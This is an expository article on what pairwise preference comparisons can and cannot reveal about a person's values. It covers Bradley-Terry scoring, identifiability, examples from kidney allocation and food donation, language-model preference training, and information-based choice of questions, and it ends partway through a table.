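# What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal about a person's values

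## What a local pairwise comparison is and how it is used to learn values

In a pairwise comparison, a person is shown two options and says which one they prefer. Economists, market researchers and transport planners have long used these comparisons to measure what people want. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have used them to learn from a person's answers how an automated system should make decisions.

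One such question is which of two patients should get a single donor kidney. The first patient is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The second is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has any other major health problem. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put this question and 27 others of the same form to 289 online participants.

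A *case* is a situation that calls for a decision, here one kidney and two particular patients (computer scientists call it the input). An *output* is something the system could do in that case, such as giving the kidney to the first patient. A *decision rule* is a fixed way of choosing an output for every possible case, including cases nobody has been asked about. A *local pairwise comparison* asks which of two outputs a person prefers in one particular case. It is a *forced choice* if the person must pick one and cannot answer "a tie" or "I can't decide".

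Researchers want to learn a rule, but they ask about cases, largely because there are too many possible rules for anyone to read and rank. Freedman and colleagues described each patient by three traits with two options each (30 or 70 years old, a light or heavy drinker, otherwise healthy or with a skin cancer in remission). That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. There are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible rules that name a winner for every pair, but participants answered the 28 questions in seven minutes on average.

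### Where researchers use these questions

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) covers a second field, food donation. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The case is an incoming donation, and the outputs are the organisations that could receive it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of these organisations, which differed in, for example, their distance from the donor, the local poverty rate and how long ago they last received a donation. One of the nonprofit's worries was about the pattern over many donations, because a fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of them.

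The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected far more answers than either of these projects. It shows visitors an unavoidable accident, with one outcome if the car swerves and another if it stays on course, and asks them to click the one they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They found strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat human lives unequally came from the "trolley-type" question itself, which makes people choose who will die. If they are right, even 40 million answers can mislead about what people want, because the question biases all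 of them in the same way.

Training language models is now a major use of pairwise comparisons. The case is a prompt, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish, and the outputs are two replies to it. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training such models, Lambert notes that the interfaces differ in what they let people express. An early one for Anthropic's Claude models offered an eight-point scale with no middle, so people had to favor one reply, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena included a button for a tie. But before training, according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answers to pairs of one chosen and one rejected reply.

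### From answers to a rule

All these fields use much the same procedure. A *learner*, which is any statistical method used to do the inferring, starts with a batch of collected answers. It fits a *score model*, which gives each output in each case one number and treats every answer as a noisy comparison of two of these numbers. The learner then picks the decision rule with the highest scores.

The most common score model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the case and y and y′ for the two outputs. The chance that the person chooses y is

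P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(x,y) − V(x,y′))))

V(x,y) is the score of output y in case x, V(x,y′) is the score of its rival, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number β sets how closely the person's answers follow the scores. If y outscores y′ by 1 and β is 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person picks y with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. With the same gap and β at 2, the probability is about 88%, and it approaches 100% as β grows. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% whatever β is.

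The learner assumes a curve, called the *link function*, that turns a score gap into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve above, while the main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture that covers the food donation project, presents the Thurstone-Mosteller model with a spread at which a gap of 1 would mean a choice probability of about 84%. The same gap therefore implies different choice probabilities under different curves.

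Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting step with three imagined patients, a, b and c, and 100 judgments on each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. They write the probability that a beats b as p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)), which is the same formula with p standing for exp(βV). The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which imply win rates of 64%, 71% and 59%. The match is close but not exact. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the learner has two free numbers to fit three percentages.

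On the real survey, with 8,092 answers, the young, light-drinking and healthy patient scores 1 and the patient with the opposite traits scores 0.003. For the pair at the start of this section, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker scores 0.070, which gives an estimated 60% chance that a participant picks the younger patient. This estimate is for a randomly drawn participant, since the model is fitted to everyone's answers pooled together. Individual participants could each be quite certain but disagree about which patient to pick.

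A rule's total score is a sum with one term per case, so in principle the learner can find the best rule by choosing the highest-scoring output in each case. Freedman and colleagues, however, used the scores only to choose among matchings that gave kidneys to the largest possible number of people, because they had not asked participants whether two patients of one kind should outweigh three of another. Even so, in simulations of an exchange, patients with the most favoured profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their numbers in a real exchange.

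Lee and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and combined the models' rankings. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients. With m recipients, the first in a ranking earns m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to zero. The organisation's dispatchers see the recipients listed in order of total points. For a language model, developers use the scores in training, adjusting the model until it tends to produce replies that score well.

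### Priorities, weights and regret

A score applies to one output in one case, but people who explain how they want a system to behave often describe how it should behave across all cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) builds its account on this observation. In its model, a person holds several *priorities*, each of which ranks whole decision rules. A priority can compare any two rules, and its rankings are never circular.

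Priorities such as "save the most people", "protect my family" and "share fairly" can each be turned into a number. Suppose a rule decides which group a car spares in accidents where it must spare one of two. "Save the most people" might be measured by the fraction of cases in which the rule spares the larger group, "protect my family" by the fraction in which it spares the group with a relative in it, and "share fairly" by the long-run benefit of whoever fares worst under the rule. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that such a phrase usually allows more than one reasonable formula, and that the person who said it may not know which one they meant.

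Each priority j also has a *weight*, written ωⱼ, which is its relative importance to the person. The weights sum to 1. If uⱼ(F) is the value that priority j gives to rule F, the rule's total value is the weighted sum

U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ωₘuₘ(F)

where m is the number of priorities. *Regret* then measures how badly a learner has done. It is U(F*) − U(F̂), where F* is the best available rule by the person's true weighted priorities and F̂ is the rule that the learner came up with. A regret of zero means that no other rule would have served those priorities better. Flanigan and Si are careful about the status of U. They use it as a yardstick for losses in learning and do not claim that the rule with the highest U is the one the person would most like to have, since someone with several serious priorities may have no single ranking of that kind.

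### Two recipients and two goods

They illustrate this with a small example that has two possible recipients, a and b, and two equally likely cases. In each case, one good must go to either a or b. Both goods are worth the same to whoever gets them. There are only four possible decision rules: aa gives both goods to a, ab gives the first to a and the second to b, ba does the reverse, and bb gives both to b.

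Let "share fairly" be twice the average benefit of the worse-off recipient, where getting a good counts as 1 and going without counts as 0. Its value is 1 under ab and ba, because each recipient gets a good half the time, and 0 under aa and bb, because the same recipient always goes without. Suppose that a is the person's sister, and let "protect my family" be the fraction of goods that go to her. ("Save the most people" doesn't distinguish the rules, because each one serves one recipient per case.) With a weight of 0.6 on sharing fairly and 0.4 on family, the weighted sums are as follows.

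| Rule | Share fairly | Protect my family | Weighted total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ab | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

A learner that settles on aa looks after the sister but loses half the value it could have had. A learner can also be wrong about the weights and lose nothing, because any weight on sharing fairly above one third makes ab and ba the best rules. An estimate of 0.9 would therefore lead to the same choice as the true 0.6.

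Two problems can prevent a learner from working out those weights. The first is having too few answers. If a person has chosen a in seven out of ten answers to the same question, the underlying chance might be 60% or 80%, and more answers will narrow the range. The second is that different weights can produce the same chances of each answer, in which case more answers don't help. Suppose that every pair in a kidney survey had matched a patient with another of the same age. A participant who cares a great deal about age and one who does not care at all could then give identical answers. The weight on age would not be *identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data of this kind, under the stated assumptions, would not determine it uniquely. Flanigan and Si test for this by supposing that the learner asks the person every possible local question infinitely often, and so knows the exact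 chance of each answer. They then check whether two different sets of weights could have produced the same chances.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of known features. It distinguishes between predicting a person's answers to new questions and recovering the weights behind them. If the answers contain no noise, the number of comparisons needed for good prediction grows only in proportion to the number of features. Recovering the weights is harder. When the learner cannot choose the pairs, there are many sources of pairs for which no manageable number of answers is enough, even without noise. A learner that chooses its own pairs can recover the weights with a manageable number. A high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that a model has found what the person cares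 about.

### Two assumptions behind the procedure

Flanigan and Si identify two assumptions in this way of learning values. The first is that asking about one case at a time is enough. In the example there are only two local questions, whether a or b should get the first good and whether a or b should get the second. Neither question includes what happens to the other good, which someone who wants to share fairly might need to know. A similar concern arose in the food donation project, where a fifth of the organisations could end up with 70% of the donations after a long series of decisions that each looked sensible.

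The second assumption is that people can always decide. A forced choice records the same answer whether the person was sure, indifferent or torn. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public, who were asked to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney and to explain their choices. Six of the 20 voiced uncertainty or low confidence in their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed an opinion during the interview. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common such doubts are in the population, and a long interview may prompt second thoughts that a quick online survey would not.

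## What comparisons establish when a single score lies behind every answer

Score models assume that everything a person cares about fits into one score for each output in each case, and that a decision rule's value is the sum of the scores of the outputs it picks. This is the most favourable assumption for pairwise comparisons, because it rules out priorities such as equality that depend on many cases at once. Even so, how much a learner can infer from the answers depends on the noise in them.

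### Answers without noise

Suppose someone who never makes a mistake has scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three possible outputs, a, b and c. They will always pick a over b, b over c and a over c. Someone with scores of 100, 2 and 1 would give the same answers, and so would someone with scores of 3, 2.99 and 1.

Noiseless answers fix only the order of the scores. If the scores V fit the answers, so do V³, exp(V) and any other transformation that keeps higher scores higher. The learner could even use a different transformation in each case, because local questions only compare outputs within the same case.

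Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, illustrate this with a choice between QR codes, where the chooser earns a euro for every black square in the code they pick. With unlimited time, the chooser counts the squares and always takes the code with the most. An observer learns which code is best but not whether it was ahead by one euro or by a hundred. With only a few seconds, the chooser can check a handful of squares and sometimes picks the wrong code. These mistakes are more common when the counts are close, so an observer can estimate the difference in value from how often they occur.

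A ranking is enough when a system can choose its output in each case without affecting other cases. The best rule is then to pick the top-ranked output every time, no matter how much better it is than the rest. Strength of preference matters when a better output in one case means a worse output in another, as when a charity has one van and two urgent deliveries.

### What Bradley-Terry noise adds

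Write P for the Bradley-Terry probability that the person picks y over y′ in case x. The *odds* are the probability of picking y divided by the probability of picking y′, which works out at exp(β(V(x,y) − V(x,y′))). Their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, is therefore just the score gap times β:

L(y,y′) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(V(x,y) − V(x,y′))

With unlimited answers, the learner knows P exactly and so knows the left-hand side. Now suppose that some other scores W, with their own noise setting γ, fit the same answers. Then for every pair of outputs in every case,

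γ(W(x,y) − W(x,y′)) = β(V(x,y) − V(x,y′))

Choose one output in each case as a reference point, call it y₀, and put it in place of y′. Rearranging gives

W(x,y) = kV(x,y) + c(x), where k = β/γ and c(x) = W(x,y₀) − kV(x,y₀)

The factor k is the same everywhere, and c(x) depends on the case but not on the output. The scores are therefore identifiable up to one common factor and a separate constant for each case. (This needs a chain of comparisons linking all the outputs in a case. If people compare a with b and c with d but never compare across the two pairs, the learner can't place one pair relative to the other.)

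Neither gap in the learner's knowledge affects the choice of rule. A rule picks exactly one output in each case, so adding c(x) to every score in a case raises every rule's total by the same amount, and multiplying all the scores by k multiplies every total by k. So if the model is right, unlimited answers lead to a rule with zero regret, even when improving one case means making another worse.

But k is the same in every case only because the learner assumed that β is. In the model Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study, the noise depends on how much time the person has to decide, and choices depend on the score divided by the noise. A gap of 2 with twice the noise produces the same choices as a gap of 1. If someone rushes through the hard cases and takes their time over the easy ones, a learner that assumes a single β will underestimate how much the hard cases matter to them. Local questions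 can't reveal this error, again because they don't compare outputs across cases.

### How the assumed curve supplies the strength

The link function converts a choice frequency into a distance, so the relative strength of two preferences depends on which function is used. Suppose a person picks their favourite 73.1% of the time in one comparison and 99% of the time in another. Under the logistic curve, the log-odds are 1.0 and 4.6, so the second preference is 4.6 times as strong as the first. Under the normal curve, the gaps are 0.616 and 2.326 standard deviations, so it is about 3.8 times as strong.

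This difference can change which rule is better, even though the person's answers are the same. Suppose a new rule gives the preferred output in the 99% case but the worse output in four other cases, each as common as the first, where the person picks the better output 73.1% of the time. On the logistic reading, the gain of 4.6 outweighs the four losses of 1.0 each, so the new rule is better. On the normal reading, the gain is 2.33 and the losses add up to 2.46, so the old rule is better.

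More answers will not always show which curve is right. If each case has only two outputs, as in the Moral Machine's accidents, either curve can fit any set of percentages perfectly, because the learner can set the score gap in each case to match its percentage. A case with three outputs allows only a weak check. If the person picks a over b 73.1% of the time and b over c 73.1% of the time, the logistic curve predicts 88.1% for a over c and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Telling these predictions apart reliably would take several thousand answers to each of the three questions.

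### Checking whether one score fits

The check works because gaps add up. The gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c is the gap from a to c, so under Bradley-Terry

L(a,b) + L(b,c) = L(a,c)

In Freedman and colleagues' example of three imagined patients, a beat b 63 times in 100, b beat c 58 times and a beat c 72 times. The log-odds for the first two pairs are 0.53 and 0.32. If a single score lies behind every answer, the log-odds for a against c should be their sum, 0.85, so a should beat c about 70 times. With 100 judgments per pair, a difference of two is well within sampling error.

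Snack choices from an experiment by John Clithero fail the check badly. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports that participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Adding the log-odds for the first two pairs predicts about 88% for the third.

A failure of this size shows that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the answers, but it doesn't show why. The noise might follow another curve, some pairs might be harder to compare than others, or the answers might come from people with different tastes. A different curve alone cannot explain the snack data, because any model with one score per option and the same noise for every pair requires KitKat to beat fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. Its lead over them must be at least as large as its lead over M&M's.

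The check covers only the outputs within one case, so passing it doesn't establish whether β is the same in the next case.

A learner still produces scores when the check fails. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predicted percentages are closest to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The scores can therefore depend on which questions the researcher asked.

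In the snack data, the ranking depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.92 for KitKat, 0 for fruit snacks and −0.10 for M&M's. Fruit snacks rank above M&M's even though people chose M&M's in 58% of the comparisons between the two. If people compare M&M's with fruit snacks ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, and the percentages stay the same, M&M's rank above fruit snacks, with scores of about 1.11 for KitKat, 0.26 for M&M's and 0 for fruit snacks.

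### A small gap or a hard comparison

In one-score models, a 60% choice share means that the options are nearly equal. Si points out that the person may instead have found them hard to compare. A laptop buyer can easily choose between two laptops that differ only in colour, but will waver much more between two with different operating systems, speeds and storage, even if one would suit the buyer far better.

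The models that Si examines allow for this by dividing the score gap by the difficulty of the pair:

P(a over b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / d(a,b))

F is the link function, and d(a,b) is a positive number that is larger for harder comparisons. With a logistic F, a share of 60% means that the gap between the two scores, divided by the difficulty, is about 0.4. The gap could be 0.4 with a difficulty of 1, or 4 with a difficulty of 10. In the second case, the person loses ten times as much with each wrong choice, and a learner that ignores difficulty will treat the matter as unimportant.

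Si describes tests that can detect difficulty in one person's choices. Suppose someone picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c only 60% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, a one-score model would predict at least 90% for the last pair. With a logistic curve and a difficulty of 1 for each of the other pairs, the difficulty of comparing a with c has to be about 11. This rules out models in which difficulty behaves like distance, because the difficulty of comparing a with c could then be at most 2, the sum of the other two. The answers still fit a model in which every pair can have its own difficulty, because the person favours a over b, b over c and a over c.

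That last model cannot recover strength of preference. Because each pair has its own unknown difficulty, any share above 50% fits any positive gap, so the learner knows only the order. Researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty to learn the strength. They also need to be careful with pooled data, since Si finds that differences between people explain the snack choices well without any variation in difficulty.

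### Recovering an order from finitely many answers

The order itself doesn't depend on a particular curve. It is also easy to find when there are few options and no noise. The 28 questions in the kidney survey would determine an error-free person's ranking of the eight kinds of patient. Finding the order is harder when there are infinitely many options, such as every possible amount of money or every lottery over a set of prizes, because researchers can ask about only a tiny fraction of the pairs and must fill in the rest.

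*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) shows how this can go wrong. In one example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger number. The experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1 and assumes only that the preference is continuous, meaning that tiny changes to two options do not reverse a clear preference between them.

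After any finite number of questions, the experimenter has used some smallest fraction, s. One possible score curve falls from 2 at the number 0 to 0 at s, then rises steadily to 1 at the number 1. This curve is continuous and agrees with every answer so far, yet it ranks 0 above 1. If the next question uses a smaller fraction, a similar curve with its drop closer to zero still fits. So no finite number of these questions settles whether the person prefers 1 to 0. The complete infinite list of answers would rule out ranking 0 above 1, because a continuous curve would have no interval left in which to drop.

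The experimenter could settle this pair by asking about it directly, but the problem extends beyond this pair. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever the person's true preference over options of this kind, a learner can choose preferences that fit every answer so far but approach total indifference as answers accumulate.

Their remedy is to assume that some options are objectively better, for example that everyone prefers more money to less. The plunging curve violates this assumption where it falls. Suppose the true preference and all the fitted ones satisfy the assumption, and the questions eventually use options from across the whole range and compare every pair of the options used. Then the fitted preferences converge on the true one, whichever preference the learner picks at each stage from those that fit.

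A later version of this work, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020), replaces the assumption with a broader one called *local strictness*. If x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x must be strictly preferred to some option very close to y. This rules out whole regions of indifference. The set of candidate preferences must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to a preference outside the set.

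These conditions also allow for mistakes. When the questions are drawn at random and exact ties almost never come up, it's enough that the person picks the option they prefer more than half the time. The learner chooses the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest answers, and this choice converges on the true preference as answers accumulate. The learner doesn't need an estimate of how often the person makes mistakes or whether mistakes are more common for some pairs. Whether the person picks one option 60% or 99% of the time, the learner can treat the answers as evidence of which option they prefer, without estimating how much more they prefer it.

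Chambers and colleagues also show how quickly the estimate converges when the set of candidate preferences is not too flexible. The number of answers needed grows at most in proportion to (1/r²) ln(1/δ). δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and r is roughly how much more often the person's answers agree with their true preference than with the hardest rival to rule out. Halving r can therefore quadruple the number of answers needed.

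The assumption that more is better suits money, but Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in settings such as school choice, where families disagree about which schools are best. People also have no obvious common ranking of patients or written replies, so anyone trying to learn preferences over these would have to justify some other limit on the preferences they consider.

Scores are harder to recover than orders, even in these well-behaved settings. Take again a person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1. The scores x, x², x³ and so on all represent this preference. But as the power grows, the score of every number below 1 approaches 0, while the score of 1 stays at 1. A learner that picked these scores in turn would have the right order at every step, but its scores would approach a limit that shows indifference among all numbers below 1.

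*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that scores can fit ever larger sets of answers and still converge on the wrong function, even when they are of a kind that each preference determines uniquely, apart from scale and starting point. The paper also proves that recovery works for a broad class of models in which people choose between uncertain monetary payoffs and always prefer a gamble that pays more in every circumstance. In the standard version of these models, the learner can recover both the person's beliefs about what is likely and the value they place on each sum of money. Choices between gambles involve trade-offs between risks and payoffs that are absent from a plain choice between two patients.

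### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the difference between order and strength to language models. A prompt is a case and a model is a decision rule, except that it can choose its replies with some randomness. The developer can build only the models in a *feasible set*, such as those close enough to an existing model. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which reply is better on each prompt can select the developer's favourite feasible model for every possible preference and feasible set.

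The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose that model 1 gives the better reply to a medical question and model 2 gives the better reply to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem. They agree on which reply is better for each prompt, so they give identical answers no matter how many comparisons they make. An algorithm given only those answers must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

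The theorem depends on the feasible set. If the developer could build a model that gave the better reply to both prompts, that model would be the best choice for both developers, and the order would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum therefore looked for signs of trade-offs in training. They followed 100 validation examples during one run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that adjusts a language model directly from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The model improved on average, but for 27% of the examples it favored the rejected reply more at the end than at the start. These declines may not reflect trade-offs, because a model can also get worse on some examples by learning poorly from the training data.

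One solution is to ask people the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. In one study, five workers gave more than 25,000 of these judgments, with no real money changing hands. Naming an amount reportedly made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. A small test found about 67% agreement between workers. In theory, if a dollar always has the same value to the person and the judgments cover every prompt and pair of replies, a model trained to maximise the resulting scores will be the best feasible one.

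Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with CDPO, a version that trains on the amounts of money. In their first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so workers could judge which they preferred overall. CDPO selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, against 83.3% for DPO. The methods gave different results in 48 trials, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. A tie counted as correct for both. The theorem covers the worst case, and in this small setting order alone was usually enough to identify the preferred model.

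The second experiment used a separate scoring model instead of people to label pairs of replies. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a language model, with DPO on labels that gave only the better reply, and with CDPO on labels that gave the exact score gap. CDPO produced an average score 50% higher than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. But people can't report exact gaps, so this mostly shows how much knowing the strength of preferences would help if researchers could measure it perfectly.

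For the third experiment, the researchers repeated the training with the workers' real judgments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the replies differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where the replies differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
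| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was hardly better overall, but it did better on the comparisons that mattered more and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum expected this pattern, but the gains are modest and they give no margins of error. The results varied with a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. On the first measure, CDPO led by 15 percentage points at the loosest setting they tried and had no lead at the tightest.

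### Whether noise can make up for the missing strength

The theorem assumes that answers follow the developer's order without error. With Bradley-Terry noise, the two developers in the proof would give different answers. The one who cares most about the medical question would pick the safer reply almost every time but choose less consistently on the poem, while the other would do the opposite. Unlimited answers would then determine the scores up to a common factor and a constant for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove in their appendix that knowing the scores to this extent is enough to rank all the models correctly. Noise in the answers could therefore, in principle, make it possible to select the best feasible model, which error-free answers don't allow.

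Choice shares show how much an improvement matters only if people choose less consistently when less is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample. Nearly everyone will pick a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both choice shares are close to 100%, so a Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally important. If correct spelling were worth only 0.2 on a logistic scale with β at 1, people would have to pick the misspelt reply about 45% of the time.

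Careless clicks make large gaps between scores even harder to measure. Choosing one option 99% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and 99.9% corresponds to 6.9. If someone presses the wrong button once in every hundred questions, the share can't exceed 99%, so no gap will look larger than 4.6, however large it really is.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the Bradley-Terry model against their workers' judgments. The amounts of money clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would, which they take as evidence against the model. But Bradley-Terry describes the noise when someone compares the same pair repeatedly, and it doesn't require the gaps across different pairs to follow any particular curve. In a more relevant test, they predicted the amounts for new pairs, and the average squared error was 56% lower after training on amounts than after training on choices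 alone. Some of this advantage is expected, since the better method had trained on the same quantity it was predicting.

Their last objection is that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so nobody observes how often a person would choose each one. A learner can partly get around this by pooling similar prompts and replies. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes response times as a more direct signal of preference strength, reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry models also learn some information about strength. On several synthetic datasets, the distances they learned were consistently correlated with the true ones. The paper cautions that this signal can be weak and noisy and may depend on the model's assumptions being correct. Researchers also choose how synthetic choices depend on the scores, so the result shows that a learner can recover strength when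 the noise reflects it, but doesn't establish that people's mistakes reflect how much they care.

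## How much information one answer carries

Under the right assumptions, unlimited answers can determine a person's scores. In practice, Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person plausible, and expect more to quickly become a burden. With so few answers, it matters how much a learner gets from each one.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Information theory measures information in *bits*. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. An answer with a 50% chance carries 1 bit, one with a 12.5% chance carries 3 bits, and one that was certain carries none.

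The *entropy* of an answer, written H, is the average of these amounts, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Entropy is highest when all possible answers are equally likely, so a two-way answer carries at most 1 bit, a three-way answer at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, and a four-way answer at most 2 bits. Most answers carry less. If a person picks one of two options 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. Adding "I can't decide" to a two-way question raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, but if someone gives that answer 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.37 bits.

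These ceilings limit how quickly anyone can learn a ranking. Ten items can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. Twenty-one two-way answers can come out in only 2²¹, or 2,097,152, ways, so sorting ten items needs at least 22 answers (log₂(10!) is about 21.8). Freedman and colleagues asked 28 questions about the eight kinds of patient in their kidney survey, where the minimum is 16 (log₂(8!) is about 15.3). Researchers could get close to these minimums only if they chose each question based on the earlier answers and the person never made a mistake.

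An answer can have high entropy and still reveal little about the person. If someone decides by tossing a coin, their answer has an entropy of 1 bit but reveals nothing about what they value. The *mutual information* between the answer and the weights is the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights. It can also be calculated for other unknowns, such as which of two options a person prefers. Suppose the learner considers both options equally likely to be the favourite and knows that the person picks their favourite 73% of the time. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.84 bits come from the person's inconsistency and only 0.16 bits are about the preference.

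### How answers cut up the space of weights

When scores are weighted sums of known features, the effect of an answer is simple to describe geometrically. Suppose there are three features, and their weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are never negative and sum to 1. The possible sets of weights then form a triangle, with all the weight on a single feature at each corner.

Option a is 0.4 higher than option b on feature 1, b is 0.2 higher on feature 2, and they are equal on feature 3. Someone who never makes a mistake picks a if 0.4ω₁ is greater than 0.2ω₂, that is, if ω₂ is less than twice ω₁. The boundary between the two answers is a plane that cuts the triangle along a straight line, with two thirds of the triangle on the side where people pick a and one third on the other.

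If every point in the triangle was equally likely beforehand, picking a gives the learner log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, and picking b gives log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is 0.92 bits. A line that cut the triangle in half would give 1 bit. If one option were better on every feature, the plane would miss the inside of the triangle and the answer would give no information, because everyone would choose that option, whatever their weights.

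Bits measure the size of the remaining space but not its shape. Suppose the possible weights form a square with sides of length 1, and ten answers each cut what remains in half, for a total of 10 bits. If all the cuts are parallel to one side, they leave a strip 1/1024 wide and still 1 long, so two remaining candidates can be as far apart as before in one direction. If the cuts alternate between the two directions, they leave a square with sides of 1/32, in which no two candidates are more than about 0.044 apart.

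Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, try to prevent these long strips. An established market research method chooses each question to cut the remaining region roughly in half, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and no one knew whether the region always shrinks to a single point. Wei, Liu and Xu instead choose a round of cuts at right angles to each other, then build pairs of options that produce those cuts. They prove that the greatest distance between remaining candidates shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. The proof assumes error-free answers, and with real people, one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the true weights.

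Another approach is to ask the question whose less helpful answer would rule out the most candidates. In a driving simulator example from Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the car drove erratically before anyone had answered a question, kept to its lane after 30 answers and avoided collisions after 70.

### Choosing the next question when answers are noisy

If people make mistakes, an answer makes some weights less likely instead of ruling them out. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights and updates it after every answer. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy it would still have if the learner knew the weights:

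gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

The term on the left is the learner's total uncertainty about what the person will say, and the average on the right is the part that comes from noise. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues named the strategy of asking the question with the highest gain *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD, in their 2011 paper *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. BALD favors questions where each candidate set of weights gives a confident prediction but the predictions disagree.

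Suppose there are two features whose weights sum to 1, the weight on feature 1 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. The learner can ask one of two questions.

In the trade-off question, one option scores 1 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2, and the other has those scores reversed. The gap between them is ω₁ − ω₂, which is −0.4 or 0.4, so β times the gap is −4 or 4. In the single-feature question, one option scores 1 on feature 1 and the other scores 0, with no difference on feature 2. The gap is then ω₁, so β times the gap is 3 or 7.

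| | Trade-off question | Single-feature question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the option higher on feature 1, if ω₁ = 0.3 | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| Same, if ω₁ = 0.7 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Average chance | 50% | 97.6% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1.000 bits | 0.164 bits |
| Entropy if ω₁ = 0.3 | 0.130 bits | 0.275 bits |
| Entropy if ω₁ = 0.7 | 0.130 bits | 0.011 bits |
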